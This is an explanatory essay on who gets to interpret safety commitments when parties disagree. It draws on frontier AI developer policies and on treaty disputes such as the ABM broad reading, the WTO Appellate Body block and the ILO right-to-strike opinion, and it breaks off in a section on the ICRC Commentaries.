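# Who Decides What a Safety Commitment Means When the Parties Disagree

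## What has to be decided when parties disagree about a safety commitment

A safety commitment is a promise by a state or a company to limit a danger that its own activity creates. States make such promises in arms-control treaties and in the laws of war, and artificial intelligence developers make them mostly in published policies on how they will test and restrain their most capable models. Hardly any of these texts settles every case in advance, so someone has to decide what the words require and whether the party that made the promise has kept it. Interpretive authority is the power to say what a commitment means in a way that others must accept, or in practice do accept, and often the parties have never agreed who holds it.

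### Five questions inside one dispute

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer publishes a policy promising "strong safeguards before deployment". Some months later, it gives its 3,000 staff access to a new model, which they use to write code and run experiments. The model's filter against requests for help with biological weapons is half built. A newspaper finds out, critics accuse the company of breaking its promise, and the company replies that it has not deployed anything.

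The reply sounds like a statement of fact, but nobody disputes that the staff have the model. The company is making a claim about a word. Pulled apart, the quarrel contains five questions:

1. What do the words mean? Does "deployment" cover use inside the company, and how good must a safeguard be before it is strong?
2. What happened? Who had access, from which day, and which safeguards were running?
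3. Was that a breach?
4. Who is responsible? Management may have approved the release, or one team may have switched on access without asking.
5. What follows? The company might have to withdraw the model, pay a fine, publish a correction, or do nothing at all.

Answering only the second question is called fact-finding. A formal answer to the third is a compliance finding, and naming the party responsible for a prohibited act is attribution. Different bodies can do this work. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) each handle a different part of the list.

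The questions do affect each other. *Article 31*, a chapter in a legal commentary on treaty law, points out that nobody can apply a rule without already having some understanding of its scope. How investigators interpret a term also affects which facts they look for. An investigator who takes "deployment" to mean public release has no reason to ask for the staff access logs.

These questions are still worth separating, because parties can agree on nearly all of them and disagree about the rest. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives a Cold War example. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required certain radars to stand on the periphery of the national territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border. Anyone could measure the distance on a map, but that did not settle whether 400 kilometres inland was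 still the periphery. The United States did not react, and some observers thought its silence encouraged the Soviet Union to build the next radar, at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border.

### Why the words are vague, and who gains

The policies of real AI developers contain many words like "strong". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects the wording. OpenAI's policy, in the version METR compared, required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's had a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stated precautions, for models able to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. To apply that threshold, someone has to decide how much help is significant.

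Parties sometimes reach agreement only by leaving the wording vague. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004) examines UN Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq, which all fifteen members accepted in November 2002 after eight weeks of negotiation. The resolution declared Iraq in "material breach" of earlier resolutions and warned of "serious consequences". It left out the usual formula for authorising force, but did not expressly require a further vote before any state used force. When the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, they claimed the Council's authority, which France and Russia denied they had. Byers concludes that the members had knowingly accepted language that would support both sides. He finds the same device in Resolution 242, from 1967, where the French text demands Israel's withdrawal from "the occupied territories" and the English only from "territories occupied".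 Some delegates would accept the resolution in one language but not the other.

Drafters also know that they cannot foresee everything. In a passage of its AI policy quoted by METR, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while the understanding of risk is still at an early stage. Adding detail only partly solves the problem. Chayes and Chayes contrast the 1963 test-ban treaty, which is two or three pages long, with a later nuclear arms treaty the size of a telephone book. They note that precision creates its own loopholes, because a party can argue that anything missing from a long list of forbidden things must be allowed.

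Secrecy is another motive for keeping a commitment general. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a missile defence in space, but the ABM Treaty, as traditionally read, prohibited testing the "components" of one. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each planned test against classified internal rules, and the administration claimed on that basis that it was complying with the treaty. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted the same assurance from the Soviet Union. AI developers have a comparable reason to stay general, since a policy that described their filters and security controls exactly would help anyone trying to get past them.

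Whatever the motive for leaving a gap in the wording, someone has to fill it later. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen described a rule as a frame within which the person applying it must choose, and looser wording widens the frame. Venzke, in *How Interpretation Makes International Law*, calls the ability to get one's reading accepted as the new reference point "semantic authority" and treats using it as a way of making law. A party with the means to act on its reading can also put it into effect. No court had jurisdiction over the dispute about Resolution 1441, so the reading held by the governments with troops on the border took effect. According to press accounts that Byers cites, French diplomats had privately advised Washington to skip a second resolution and rely on its own interpretation. The developer in the invented case is in much the same position because it controls the model. Its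 reading of "deployment" takes effect on the day it opens access, whereas the critics have to find someone able to impose theirs.

### The rules for reading a treaty

International law has rules for interpreting treaties, in Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. As customary law, they also bind states that never joined the Convention. They do not govern a company's policy, but they are the nearest thing to an agreed method, and it is easy to see how they would apply to a promise of "strong safeguards before deployment" in a treaty between states.

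Article 31 starts from good faith and the ordinary meaning of the terms. In software, to deploy a system is to put it into service, which counts against the developer. The terms must also be read in context, and a separate chapter on "internal use" would suggest that "deployment" means something else. The treaty's object and purpose matter too. If the treaty exists to keep weapons advice from the public, releasing a system to vetted staff hardly affects that purpose, but if the worry is a model that escapes human control, staff use may be the most dangerous stage.

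Together with the context, the interpreter must take into account any later agreement between the parties about the meaning, any later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other rules of international law that apply between them. If every party had for years reported its safeguards before giving staff access, that practice would count for a lot. The usual conduct of AI companies would not count in the same way. Under the conclusions the UN endorsed in 2018, the conduct of non-state actors is not itself "subsequent practice", though it can help in assessing what states have done.

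Under Article 32, drafting history is a supplementary means of interpretation. The interpreter may use it to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31, or to determine the meaning when Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. If an early draft had said "external deployment" and the negotiators had struck out "external", that change would seriously weaken the developer's case.

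The International Law Commission's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), the work of the UN's expert body on international law, describes treaty interpretation as "a single combined operation" in which no means has automatic priority. Two honest lawyers can therefore both follow the rules and still weigh purpose against ordinary meaning differently. Later practice might settle the disagreement, but it is often missing. The ICRC notes that unanimous practice is exceedingly rare for treaties that nearly every state has joined.

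The larger gap is that Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention do not appoint anybody to apply them. In *Art and Auto-Interpretation of Treaties* (Opinio Juris, 2009), the law professor Duncan Hollis revives the jurist Leo Gross's argument that lawyers should worry less about the rule of interpretation and more about getting someone to apply it with authority. The Vienna rules gave states a common language for their disagreements, but Hollis observes that in most cases they have not accepted a common or third-party interpreter, so each interprets the treaty for itself.

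### Whose reading counts

In self-interpretation, which lawyers also call auto-interpretation, a party decides for itself what its own commitment requires. In authentic interpretation, the parties who made the commitment agree on what it means. *Authentic Interpretation in Public International Law* (Berner, 2016) traces this idea to Roman law, where the emperor made the laws and so had the last word on their meaning. An international court stated the modern version in its Jaworzina opinion of the 1920s, which said that only whoever has the power to modify or suppress a rule can interpret it authoritatively. For a treaty, that means all the parties together.

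The International Law Commission treats authentic interpretations, which the parties make by later agreement, as authoritative evidence of what they meant, but weighs them with other evidence unless the parties intended them to be binding. Some treaties settle the matter explicitly, as the North American Free Trade Agreement did by making its intergovernmental commission's interpretations binding on the tribunals that heard investors' claims. Berner thinks the line between binding and non-binding authentic interpretations may be an illusion, because parties who can rewrite a treaty are making law whenever they "interpret" it. The International Law Commission's position at least leaves a court, where there is one, some room to reject a reading that the text does not support. Without a court, it is hard to see what practical difference the distinction makes.

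When the Jaworzina principle is applied to a company's own policy, authentic interpretation and self-interpretation become the same act, because the company wrote the policy, can change it, and is the only party bound by it. After the newspaper story, the developer can issue a "clarification" that deployment has always meant release to customers, and there is no co-author to object. The problem also arose in older legal systems. German critics complained that authentic interpretations often changed the law but applied to past events as if they had not. Berner describes a sensible rule in Catholic canon law, under which an interpretation applies to past events only if it restates a meaning that was already certain. An interpretation that narrows the law, widens it or resolves a real doubt applies only to future ones. By that standard, the developer's clarification could govern its next model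 but not excuse this one.

An outsider's reading of a commitment can be binding or merely persuasive. The parties must accept a binding reading even if they think it is wrong, usually because they agreed beforehand to let that outsider decide. A persuasive reading influences them only as far as its reasoning and its author's standing convince them. Under the conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's 2018 resolution on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in treaty interpretation, the relevance of an expert body's reading of a treaty depends on the treaty itself, and a state's silence about such a reading does not by itself count as acceptance.

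An interpreter's authority can be binding in some cases but not in others. Hollis describes a dispute over what a country must do after failing to tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled against the United States, which apparently accepted the ruling as authoritative for the Mexican prisoners it named. In other cases, the US Supreme Court thought the ICJ had misread the treaty and adopted its own reading.

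### Keeping a promise and making a good one

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of outside review that a developer can submit to. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own frontier safety policy, the document that sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. An adequacy review checks whether the policy and the way the company carries it out are good enough for the risk.

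A developer whose policy promises very little can pass every compliance review, while one that falls short of an ambitious policy can still be running the safer operation. A headline that a company "passed an outside review" therefore means little unless readers know whether the review assessed compliance with the policy or the safety of the operation.

Vague wording makes the separation hard to maintain in practice. A reviewer cannot tell whether the half-built filter was a "strong" safeguard without some view of how much protection the danger calls for, which is already a judgement of adequacy. Homewood and colleagues say reviewers can either use the policy as it stands or first translate it into a list of specific controls. The list is much easier to check against, but whoever writes it decides what the policy means, quite possibly before anyone outside knows that a decision is needed.

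### Four kinds of AI commitment

Promises about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, come in four legal forms, and the default interpreter differs between them.

- A company's own policy. METR counted twelve developers with published ones in December 2025. If the policy names no interpreter, the company interprets it.
- A company policy that a statute makes enforceable, as California's SB 53 does by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. The company reads it first, but the officials who enforce the statute can contest that reading and a court can overrule it.
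- A summit pledge or accord, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that sixteen companies accepted around the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each signatory interprets it for itself.
- A treaty on frontier AI, which remains a possibility. Each state would interpret it for itself unless the treaty gave the task to a court or some other body.

Under three of the four defaults, then, the party that made the commitment also interprets it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that under voluntary commitments, the laboratories define what safety means, evaluate whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results, without having to justify their decisions before any forum. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that the pledges leading AI companies made in July 2023 were ambiguously worded and, apart from the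 commitment on public reporting, gave the public no way to verify what the companies had done. It recommends writing down, along with each goal, what evidence would be enough to show that the goal had been reached. Before it had a finished model waiting for release, the invented developer would therefore have had to define "deployment" and name the tests a safeguard must pass.

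## Choosing who has the last word: the parties, a political body or a court

Writing definitions and tests in advance reduces the number of disputes but never eliminates them. The drafters of a commitment can choose beforehand whether the parties, a political body (an organ of member states that decides by vote or consensus) or a court will settle those that remain. Governments have tried all three for decades, so it is fairly clear how each one fails.

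### The parties: one treaty, two readings

When the parties interpret a commitment themselves, they need no procedure, and a government that dislikes the other side's reading complains through its diplomats. This has considerable advantages, since the people who negotiated a clause know what they traded for it and never have to show an outsider their secrets. But a government can change its mind about what it promised, as the United States did with the 1972 ABM Treaty.

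The treaty kept the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their territory against each other's nuclear missiles, on the theory that a country without such a defence would hesitate to strike first. According to a summary by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risk, the original treaty allowed each side two defended sites at least 1,300 kilometres apart, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The ban was tighter for defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, which Article V prohibited the parties from developing, testing or deploying.

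In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a missile defence in space, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and included research on orbiting lasers. Under the traditional reading of Article V, engineers could study these only in the laboratory. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, told a television interviewer that the treaty allowed countries to test and develop systems based on new physical principles and banned only their deployment. Allied governments and members of Congress protested. Eight days later Secretary of State George Shultz told an assembly of NATO parliamentarians that this "broad" reading was legally justified, but that the administration would keep SDI within the traditional, "narrow" one.

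The legal argument came from Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser and a former federal judge. He relied on two passages. Article II defined an ABM system as one for countering strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Agreed Statement D, a note that the negotiators attached to the treaty, dealt with future systems "based on other physical principles". If anyone created such systems, the parties would discuss specific limits on them. Sofaer reasoned as follows:

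1. The words "currently consisting of" tie the definition to the technology of 1972.
2. Article V therefore bans only 1972-style interceptors, launchers and radars in space.
3. Lasers fall under Agreed Statement D alone, which restricts deployment and does not mention testing.
4. If Article II had covered future technology all along, Agreed Statement D would have had no purpose.

He added that the classified negotiating record showed Soviet delegates resisting limits on technology nobody had yet invented. He argued that if the United States could not have held the Soviet Union to the narrow reading, it had no duty to follow that reading itself.

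This is a respectable reading of the text, and it had supporters. *Weighing the Evidence*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defended the broad reading as legally correct and pointed out that it would also make SDI research faster and cheaper. But there is an answer to the fourth step. Article V does not cover fixed, land-based systems, so under the narrow reading a party could develop and test a laser on the ground, but Agreed Statement D obliged it to negotiate before deploying one. The statement therefore had a purpose under the narrow reading too, and "currently consisting of" could introduce a list of examples.

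Senator Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, reviewed the record himself and replied in three speeches in March 1987. He began with the 1972 ratification hearings, where officials had told senators, in answer to direct questions, that the treaty banned testing lasers in space. Senator James Buckley had cited that ban when he voted against the treaty. Nunn also found that American practice since 1972 was consistent with what the Senate had heard. He conceded that the negotiating record contained some ambiguity, but concluded that on balance it supported the narrow reading too. His larger complaint was constitutional. He argued that the Senate consents to a treaty as the executive branch explains it, and that this consent is worth little if a later president can substitute another meaning.

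Congress also controlled the money, and in the defence authorisation law for 1988 and 1989 it limited SDI tests to those the administration had already planned within the narrow reading. Officials had not yet gone beyond that reading in any case. In *Broad Interpretation*, a memorandum to Shultz, Paul Nitze noted that SDI's next orbital experiment followed the same restrictive ground rules as the previous one.

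The Senate then tried to prevent a repeat of the manoeuvre. In May 1988 it approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, on the condition that the United States would interpret the treaty as the President and the Senate both understood it at the time of consent. That shared understanding was to be based first on the text and then on what the executive had authoritatively told the Senate. The United States could adopt a different reading only if the Senate consented to a new agreement or Congress passed a statute. Reagan ratified the treaty but objected that no such condition could reduce a president's constitutional powers.

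In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate that the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty was the correct one. The broad reading had been a legal position for almost eight years, but the United States had never carried out a test that depended on it. Moscow had rejected the broad reading throughout, but no outside judge ever ruled on it, and Moscow's objections probably mattered less than Senator Nunn's. The Senate, a second institution inside the same state, held the executive to its promise because it had its own record of what the promise meant and could refuse to fund a breach. The Soviet side had no comparable institution. Even this check had a limit, because the United States could withdraw from the treaty, and did so in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice.

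### Commissions that need both sides

The ABM Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could discuss compliance and any situation that either side found ambiguous. Each government appointed one commissioner, and the commission met at least twice a year. It met in private and could publish nothing unless both commissioners agreed. It had no neutral chair and took no votes, so it could reach a conclusion only if both governments agreed.

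This worked well for minor disputes. In 1975 the United States complained that the Soviet Union had used an air-defence radar during missile-defence tests. The activity soon stopped, and in 1978 the commission agreed on what "tested in an ABM mode" meant. It presumably helped that neither side had to admit anything in public.

Harder questions took years to negotiate. By the 1990s the United States was building defences against shorter-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not precisely distinguish these from the strategic defences it limited. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the United States opened negotiations to draw that line. The talks ran from 1993 to 1997, but the resulting statements never entered into force. A related memorandum settled which former Soviet republics had inherited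 the treaty. The Clinton administration argued that the memorandum was not an amendment and so did not need the Senate's consent, but the Senate forced the administration to submit it by attaching a condition to another treaty. Even when two governments agree on what a treaty means, people at home can dispute whether they have interpreted it or amended it.

The commission did worst when one side was accused of a serious breach. American satellites spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the country's periphery and face outward, and this radar did neither. The Soviet Union replied that it was for tracking objects in space, a use that the treaty exempted. The commission had no power to inspect the site or reject the explanation, and the two sides argued for six years. The dispute ended in October 1989, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze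 told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty. The commission's procedure had not changed, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with Washington.

The INF Treaty's rule was precise, banning ground-launched missiles with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States raised concerns about a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia at first denied that the missile existed, then acknowledged it but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres. Russia also made its own accusations, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's Special Verification Commission met in 2016, for the first time in thirteen years, and again in 2017, but resolved neither side's complaints. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so no neutral party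 could check the claims by measurement. The United States left in August 2019 and the treaty lapsed.

A joint commission can therefore fail even when the commitment is precisely worded. Whether the dispute is over the meaning of a word or a range in kilometres, the commission cannot reach a result unless the accused party agrees. Outsiders see a long series of meetings with no published outcome, followed by one side walking out.

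### A political body that never votes

When a political body has the last word, no single party can veto the decision. The members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have about as strong a power of interpretation as any treaty gives. Under the earlier trade agreement, GATT, member governments had to approve each ruling together, so the losing side could block it. *Arrested Norm Development*, a study of how the WTO's members and judges respond to one another, recounts a European complaint that this confused settling a particular conflict with deciding what the rules mean. The WTO Agreement of 1995 separated the two. A losing party can no longer stop the members from adopting a ruling, and the members have the "exclusive authority" to adopt general interpretations when they sit as the General Council or the Ministerial Conference.

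The council in charge of the relevant agreement recommends an interpretation, and three-quarters of the members must approve it. They may not use an interpretation to bypass the rules on amendment. The procedure looks workable because the governments that made the law keep control of it, no single member can block an interpretation, and the members can correct judges who misread a clause.

*Arrested Norm Development* finds that WTO members have not adopted one such interpretation in thirty years. The European Communities asked for one in 1999, during a dispute over bananas, and did not get it. Members make nearly all their decisions by consensus and are wary of starting to vote. Self-interest probably plays a part as well, since a government that complains in one case defends itself in the next and may come to regret an interpretation it helped adopt.

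WTO members have sometimes settled what a treaty means without adopting a formal interpretation. In 2001 ministers agreed that the "reasonable interval" between publishing a technical regulation and enforcing it should normally be at least six months. The United States later began enforcing a ban on clove cigarettes only three months after publishing it, and Indonesia brought a case. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals on points of law, held that the ministers' decision was not a formal interpretation because the responsible council had never recommended it. The Appellate Body still gave effect to the decision, treating it as a later agreement between the parties under the Vienna Convention rules.

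A smaller political body may use its power more freely than outsiders would like. In July 2001, while foreign investors had claims pending against them, the three governments in the North American Free Trade Agreement issued an interpretation that bound tribunals and narrowed the standard of treatment investors could demand. The governments agreed easily because all three were potential defendants, and one tribunal remarked that the text looked more like an amendment than an interpretation. Political bodies also vote on individual cases, as the IAEA's Board of Governors does on safeguards and as the OPCW's members did in 2018 when they gave its secretariat the task of identifying who was responsible for chemical attacks.

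When a power to interpret an agreement goes unused, as at the WTO, the failure is easy to overlook because there is no bad decision to criticise. Whoever is still answering questions of meaning then settles them, which in trade law meant the judges.

### A court, and its use of experts

A court has trained judges who give reasons for their decisions and do not answer to either side. The International Court of Justice can decide a case between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and its judgment then binds them. Authorised UN bodies and agencies can ask it for an advisory opinion, which is not binding in itself.

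The judges of the International Court of Justice are generalists, though, and many treaties already have a committee of specialists who have spent decades interpreting the same few articles. The Court considered how much weight to give such a committee's reading in the case of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had expelled. It had to interpret the guarantees against arbitrary expulsion in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 2010 it held that it should "ascribe great weight" to the reading of the Human Rights Committee, the independent body that supervises the Covenant, but it reserved the right to disagree. It gave clarity and consistency as its reasons for deferring, since individuals and states both need to know what the Covenant requires.

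The Court exercised that right in *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates*. In 2017 the Emirates had ordered Qataris to leave, and Qatar sued under the convention against racial discrimination, which covers distinctions based on "national origin". The parties disagreed about whether that phrase includes a person's current nationality. The convention's expert committee had treated differences based on citizenship as potentially discriminatory. The Court considered the committee's position and analyzed the text and drafting history itself. In 2021 it decided by eleven votes to six that the phrase did not cover current nationality, and Qatar's claim failed at the preliminary stage.

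The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Court relied on its own answer in both. In *Diallo* it cited the committee as corroboration for an answer it had already worked out. It kept to its own answer in the Qatar case even though the committee had reached a different one.

A third case concerned the same point, in a dispute that had paralysed part of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which gives seats to employers and workers as well as governments. The ILO's Convention No. 87, from 1948, protects freedom of association but does not mention strikes. The ILO's Governing Body appoints a Committee of Experts, now twenty people serving in a personal capacity, to review how states apply the conventions. In 1959 the committee suggested that a ban on strikes might conflict with Convention No. 87. By 1992 it held that unions' right to organise their "activities" includes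 striking.

Employers' representatives had been contesting this since 1989. Every year a committee of governments, employers and workers chooses cases of non-compliance to discuss. In 2012 the employers refused to take up any that involved the right to strike, the employers and workers could not agree on a list, and the committee examined no cases. It has avoided the right to strike in its conclusions on individual cases under the convention ever since. In 2013 the employers demanded that the experts' reports include a caveat that the experts' views were not legally authoritative. They argued that under the ILO's constitution only the International Court of Justice could interpret a convention.

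The ILO constitution provides that any dispute over its interpretation "shall be referred for decision" to the International Court of Justice. When the workers' group asked for a referral in July 2023, the employers opposed it. HAMK's *ILO*, a trade-union account of the vote on 10 November 2023, counts 19 governments and the 14 workers' delegates in favour, seven governments and the 14 employers' delegates against, and two abstentions. The IOE's *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue*, a statement by the international employers' organisation, objected that the referral undermined the ILO's own conference, where employers and workers can negotiate a rule. Each group largely favoured the interpreter that was more likely to decide in its favour.

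The ILO's Governing Body asked the International Court of Justice to decide "urgently" whether Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. The answer took two and a half years. On 21 May 2026, in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the Court held by ten votes to four that it does. The Court reasoned that the word "activities" in the convention was broad enough to include strikes, and that strikes serve the convention's purpose. It found the drafting history inconclusive. It gave the ILO's supervisory bodies "great weight", but only as a supplementary means of confirming the conclusion it had already reached.

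In all three cases, the Court reached its own reading first, and there is no sign that the experts changed the outcome. Their influence came earlier, as most states that joined Convention No. 87 accepted their view over the years and regional human rights courts relied on it. When the dispute reached The Hague, the judges could point to that agreement.

The Court's finding of a "common understanding" is open to criticism. The Court accepted that a number of states had clearly opposed the experts' reading, and that their opposition ruled out any agreement through later practice. It then based the common understanding on two human rights covenants that most of the same states have joined. For some states that were not party to the covenants, or had reservations to them, it relied partly on silence. It counted Saint Lucia because nothing indicated that the country had ever objected. This is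 hard to reconcile with the UN's 2018 conclusions, under which silence about an expert body's reading is not in itself acceptance. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with the outcome but criticises how the Court dealt with state consent.

The opinion also left out the question that had caused the dispute, which was whether the Committee of Experts was competent to derive a right to strike from the convention and to specify its limits. The workers' original request included this question, but the Governing Body dropped it before the vote, and the International Court of Justice declined to put it back or to address the content or conditions of the right. So the next argument, perhaps about whether a government may ban strikes in hospitals, will start with the same committee, whose authority the employers still contest. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under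 ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) describes the opinion as a turning point but probably not the end of the matter. The employers had already said they would keep pressing for a negotiated answer whatever the Court advised.

### How one member disabled a court

A court can have undisputed jurisdiction and still depend on the parties to appoint its judges. The WTO's Appellate Body was meant to have seven judges, three of whom would hear each appeal. Judges served four-year terms, renewable once. The Dispute Settlement Body, which includes all WTO members, appointed them by consensus, so one objection could leave a seat empty.

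The United States blocked a reappointment to the WTO's Appellate Body in 2016 and has prevented all new appointments since 2017, as RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* recounts. The body shrank as members' terms expired, so the United States did not need to leave the WTO or defy a ruling. Membership fell below three in December 2019, and *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), dates the loss of guaranteed access to binding two-stage review from 11 December that year. The last member's term ended in November 2020. Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* notes that the Biden administration, which took office in 2021, kept the block and wanted to deal with appeals as part of wider reform.

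The damage extends to the first stage, where panels still hear cases. Members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal stays pending indefinitely when nobody can hear it. A government that loses can therefore block the ruling by appealing. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reported that the United States did this in February 2026, after a panel ruled on American clean-energy tax credits. It appealed at the same meeting where it blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time.

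By 24 November 2026 the count had reached 102. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that Colombia made the proposal on behalf of 132 members and that the United States refused again. At the same meeting, the United States blocked Brazil's request for a panel on new American tariffs. It can block the request only once, because a second request succeeds unless every member opposes it. Brazil may well get its panel and win, only for the United States to appeal to an Appellate Body that has no members.

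The American complaint deserves consideration. *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (Office of the US Trade Representative, 2026) argues that the Appellate Body created obligations that members had never negotiated, although the rules forbid rulings that add to or diminish members' rights. For the United States, these were obligations that Congress had never approved. By November the office was citing 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Whether or not those examples hold up, a member that thought the judges had gone too far was supposed to be able to seek a corrective interpretation from three-quarters of the members. Nobody had ever made that remedy work, whereas a single member could block appointments.

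The 132 members behind Colombia's proposal make up more than three-quarters of the WTO. That is enough votes to adopt a binding interpretation of almost any WTO agreement, but they cannot fill one vacancy on the Appellate Body. The drafters set a high bar for interpretations because they worried about a majority imposing a meaning, but they let a single member veto the appointment of a judge. A rule that judges stay on until they are replaced, or that a vote follows when consensus fails, would have prevented one veto from leaving seats empty.

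Some governments have created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agree that arbitrators will hear appeals in disputes between them. It binds only governments that join, and the United States has not joined.

| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Finality | Risk of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party alone | Immediate | Knows its own aims and secrets | Low: the other side can reject it and a later government can reverse it | None, but two readings can coexist for years |
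| The parties in a joint commission | Quick on small matters; six years for Krasnoyarsk | High, with specialists from both sides | High once both agree | Very high: the accused has a veto |
| A political body | Quick on paper; no formal WTO interpretation since 1995 | Mixed: diplomats who rely on staff advice | High if the treaty makes the result binding | High where members avoid voting |
| A court | Slow: two and a half years for the ILO opinion | Strong in law, dependent on others for technical matters | High for a judgment, lower for an advisory opinion | Low once a case is under way, but a party can withhold consent or block judges |

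## Using an expert commentary with no binding force: the ICRC

States that never agreed on a judge for their treaty can still consult an outside expert on what it means. For the Geneva Conventions, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians in war, that expert is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation in Geneva. Its interpretations are not binding, but government lawyers routinely look them up. Jean Pictet edited the ICRC's Commentaries on the Conventions in the 1950s, and W. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer whom the ICRC quotes, recalled that the question "What does Pictet say about this?" had shortened more than one meeting.

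The ICRC, founded in 1863, is a private association under Swiss law. Its governing Assembly consists of Swiss citizens who choose their own new members, so no state has a seat. States have still given it a formal role. They vote alongside the Red Cross and Red Crescent societies on the Movement's Statutes, which instruct the ICRC "to work for the understanding and dissemination of knowledge" of humanitarian law and for its faithful application. In its *Commentary on the First Geneva Convention*, the ICRC infers from these tasks that it has to interpret the treaties. A delegate who asks an army to respect the law must be able to tell its officers what the law requires.

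Humanitarian law limits what warring parties may do to people, whereas arms control in the strict sense limits the weapons that states may build or keep, mostly in peacetime. The Geneva Conventions are still safety commitments, and every state has joined them.

### How the ICRC writes a Commentary

A Commentary explains a treaty article by article. Gustave Moynier, one of the ICRC's founders, wrote the first in 1870 and filled it with his own opinions. After states adopted the four current Geneva Conventions in 1949, Pictet's team published a volume on each between 1952 and 1960. Several members had followed the negotiations and could report what the delegates had in mind. Pictet told the team to write impersonally and to mark any personal opinions in the margin. In the foreword to the 1952 volume, the ICRC called the text the personal work of its authors and added that only the states could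 give an authentic interpretation.

Volumes on the two Additional Protocols of 1977 followed in 1986 and 1987. In 2011 the ICRC began to update the whole series, because decades of wars, judgments and new treaties had overtaken it. The new Commentary on the First Convention came out in 2016, the Second in 2017 and the Third in 2020. Henckaerts (2025), in *Protecting civilians in good faith*, introduced the volume on the Fourth, which protects civilians, after five years of research and consultation. Henckaerts heads the project. The 2016 volume went through these steps:

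1. Researchers collected military manuals, national laws, official statements, court judgments and scholarship. They also searched the ICRC's confidential archives for evidence of how armies had applied the Convention.
2. ICRC lawyers and outside authors drafted the articles. Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and former army officer, wrote on medical aircraft.
3. The authors commented on one another's drafts, and an editorial committee of senior lawyers from inside and outside the ICRC reviewed them.
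4. Some 60 scholars and practitioners from around the world reviewed the result.
5. The project team revised the text, the editorial committee approved it, and the ICRC put it online free of charge.

The team consulted some government and military lawyers on specific issues, but Cameron, Demeyere and colleagues (2015) write in *The updated Commentary on the First Geneva Convention* that it did not formally consult states. No government could therefore veto a sentence, though any government that dislikes the result can object that it was not formally consulted.

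The ICRC follows the Vienna Convention's rules for interpreting treaties, which can lead to conclusions that a treaty's text does not state. For example, Article 118 of the Third Geneva Convention requires states to release prisoners of war and send them home without delay once active hostilities end, and the text makes no exception for a prisoner who would face torture at home. The ICRC examined how states had dealt with prisoners who refused to return, considered the general rule against sending people into such danger, and concluded that the duty does have an exception.

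Pictet's generation could rely on having been present when the Geneva Conventions were negotiated. Their successors were not there, so they explain more of their reasoning and report other views where they know of a disagreement. Cameron and colleagues describe the new commentary as "not the final word but a solid basis for further discussion".

### A duty in other people's wars

The most disputed passage in the updated Commentaries concerns Article 1, which is the same in all four Conventions. In it, states "undertake to respect and to ensure respect for the present Convention in all circumstances". Everyone agrees that a state must obey the Convention and make its own forces obey it, but there is disagreement about what the article requires in wars the state is not fighting.

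Suppose a country sells artillery shells to an ally whose army is firing on hospitals in a neighbouring state. On the narrow reading, Article 1 does not require the seller to do anything about the attacks. On the wide reading, the seller must stop deliveries if it expects the ally to fire the shells at hospitals, and must also use its influence to end the attacks.
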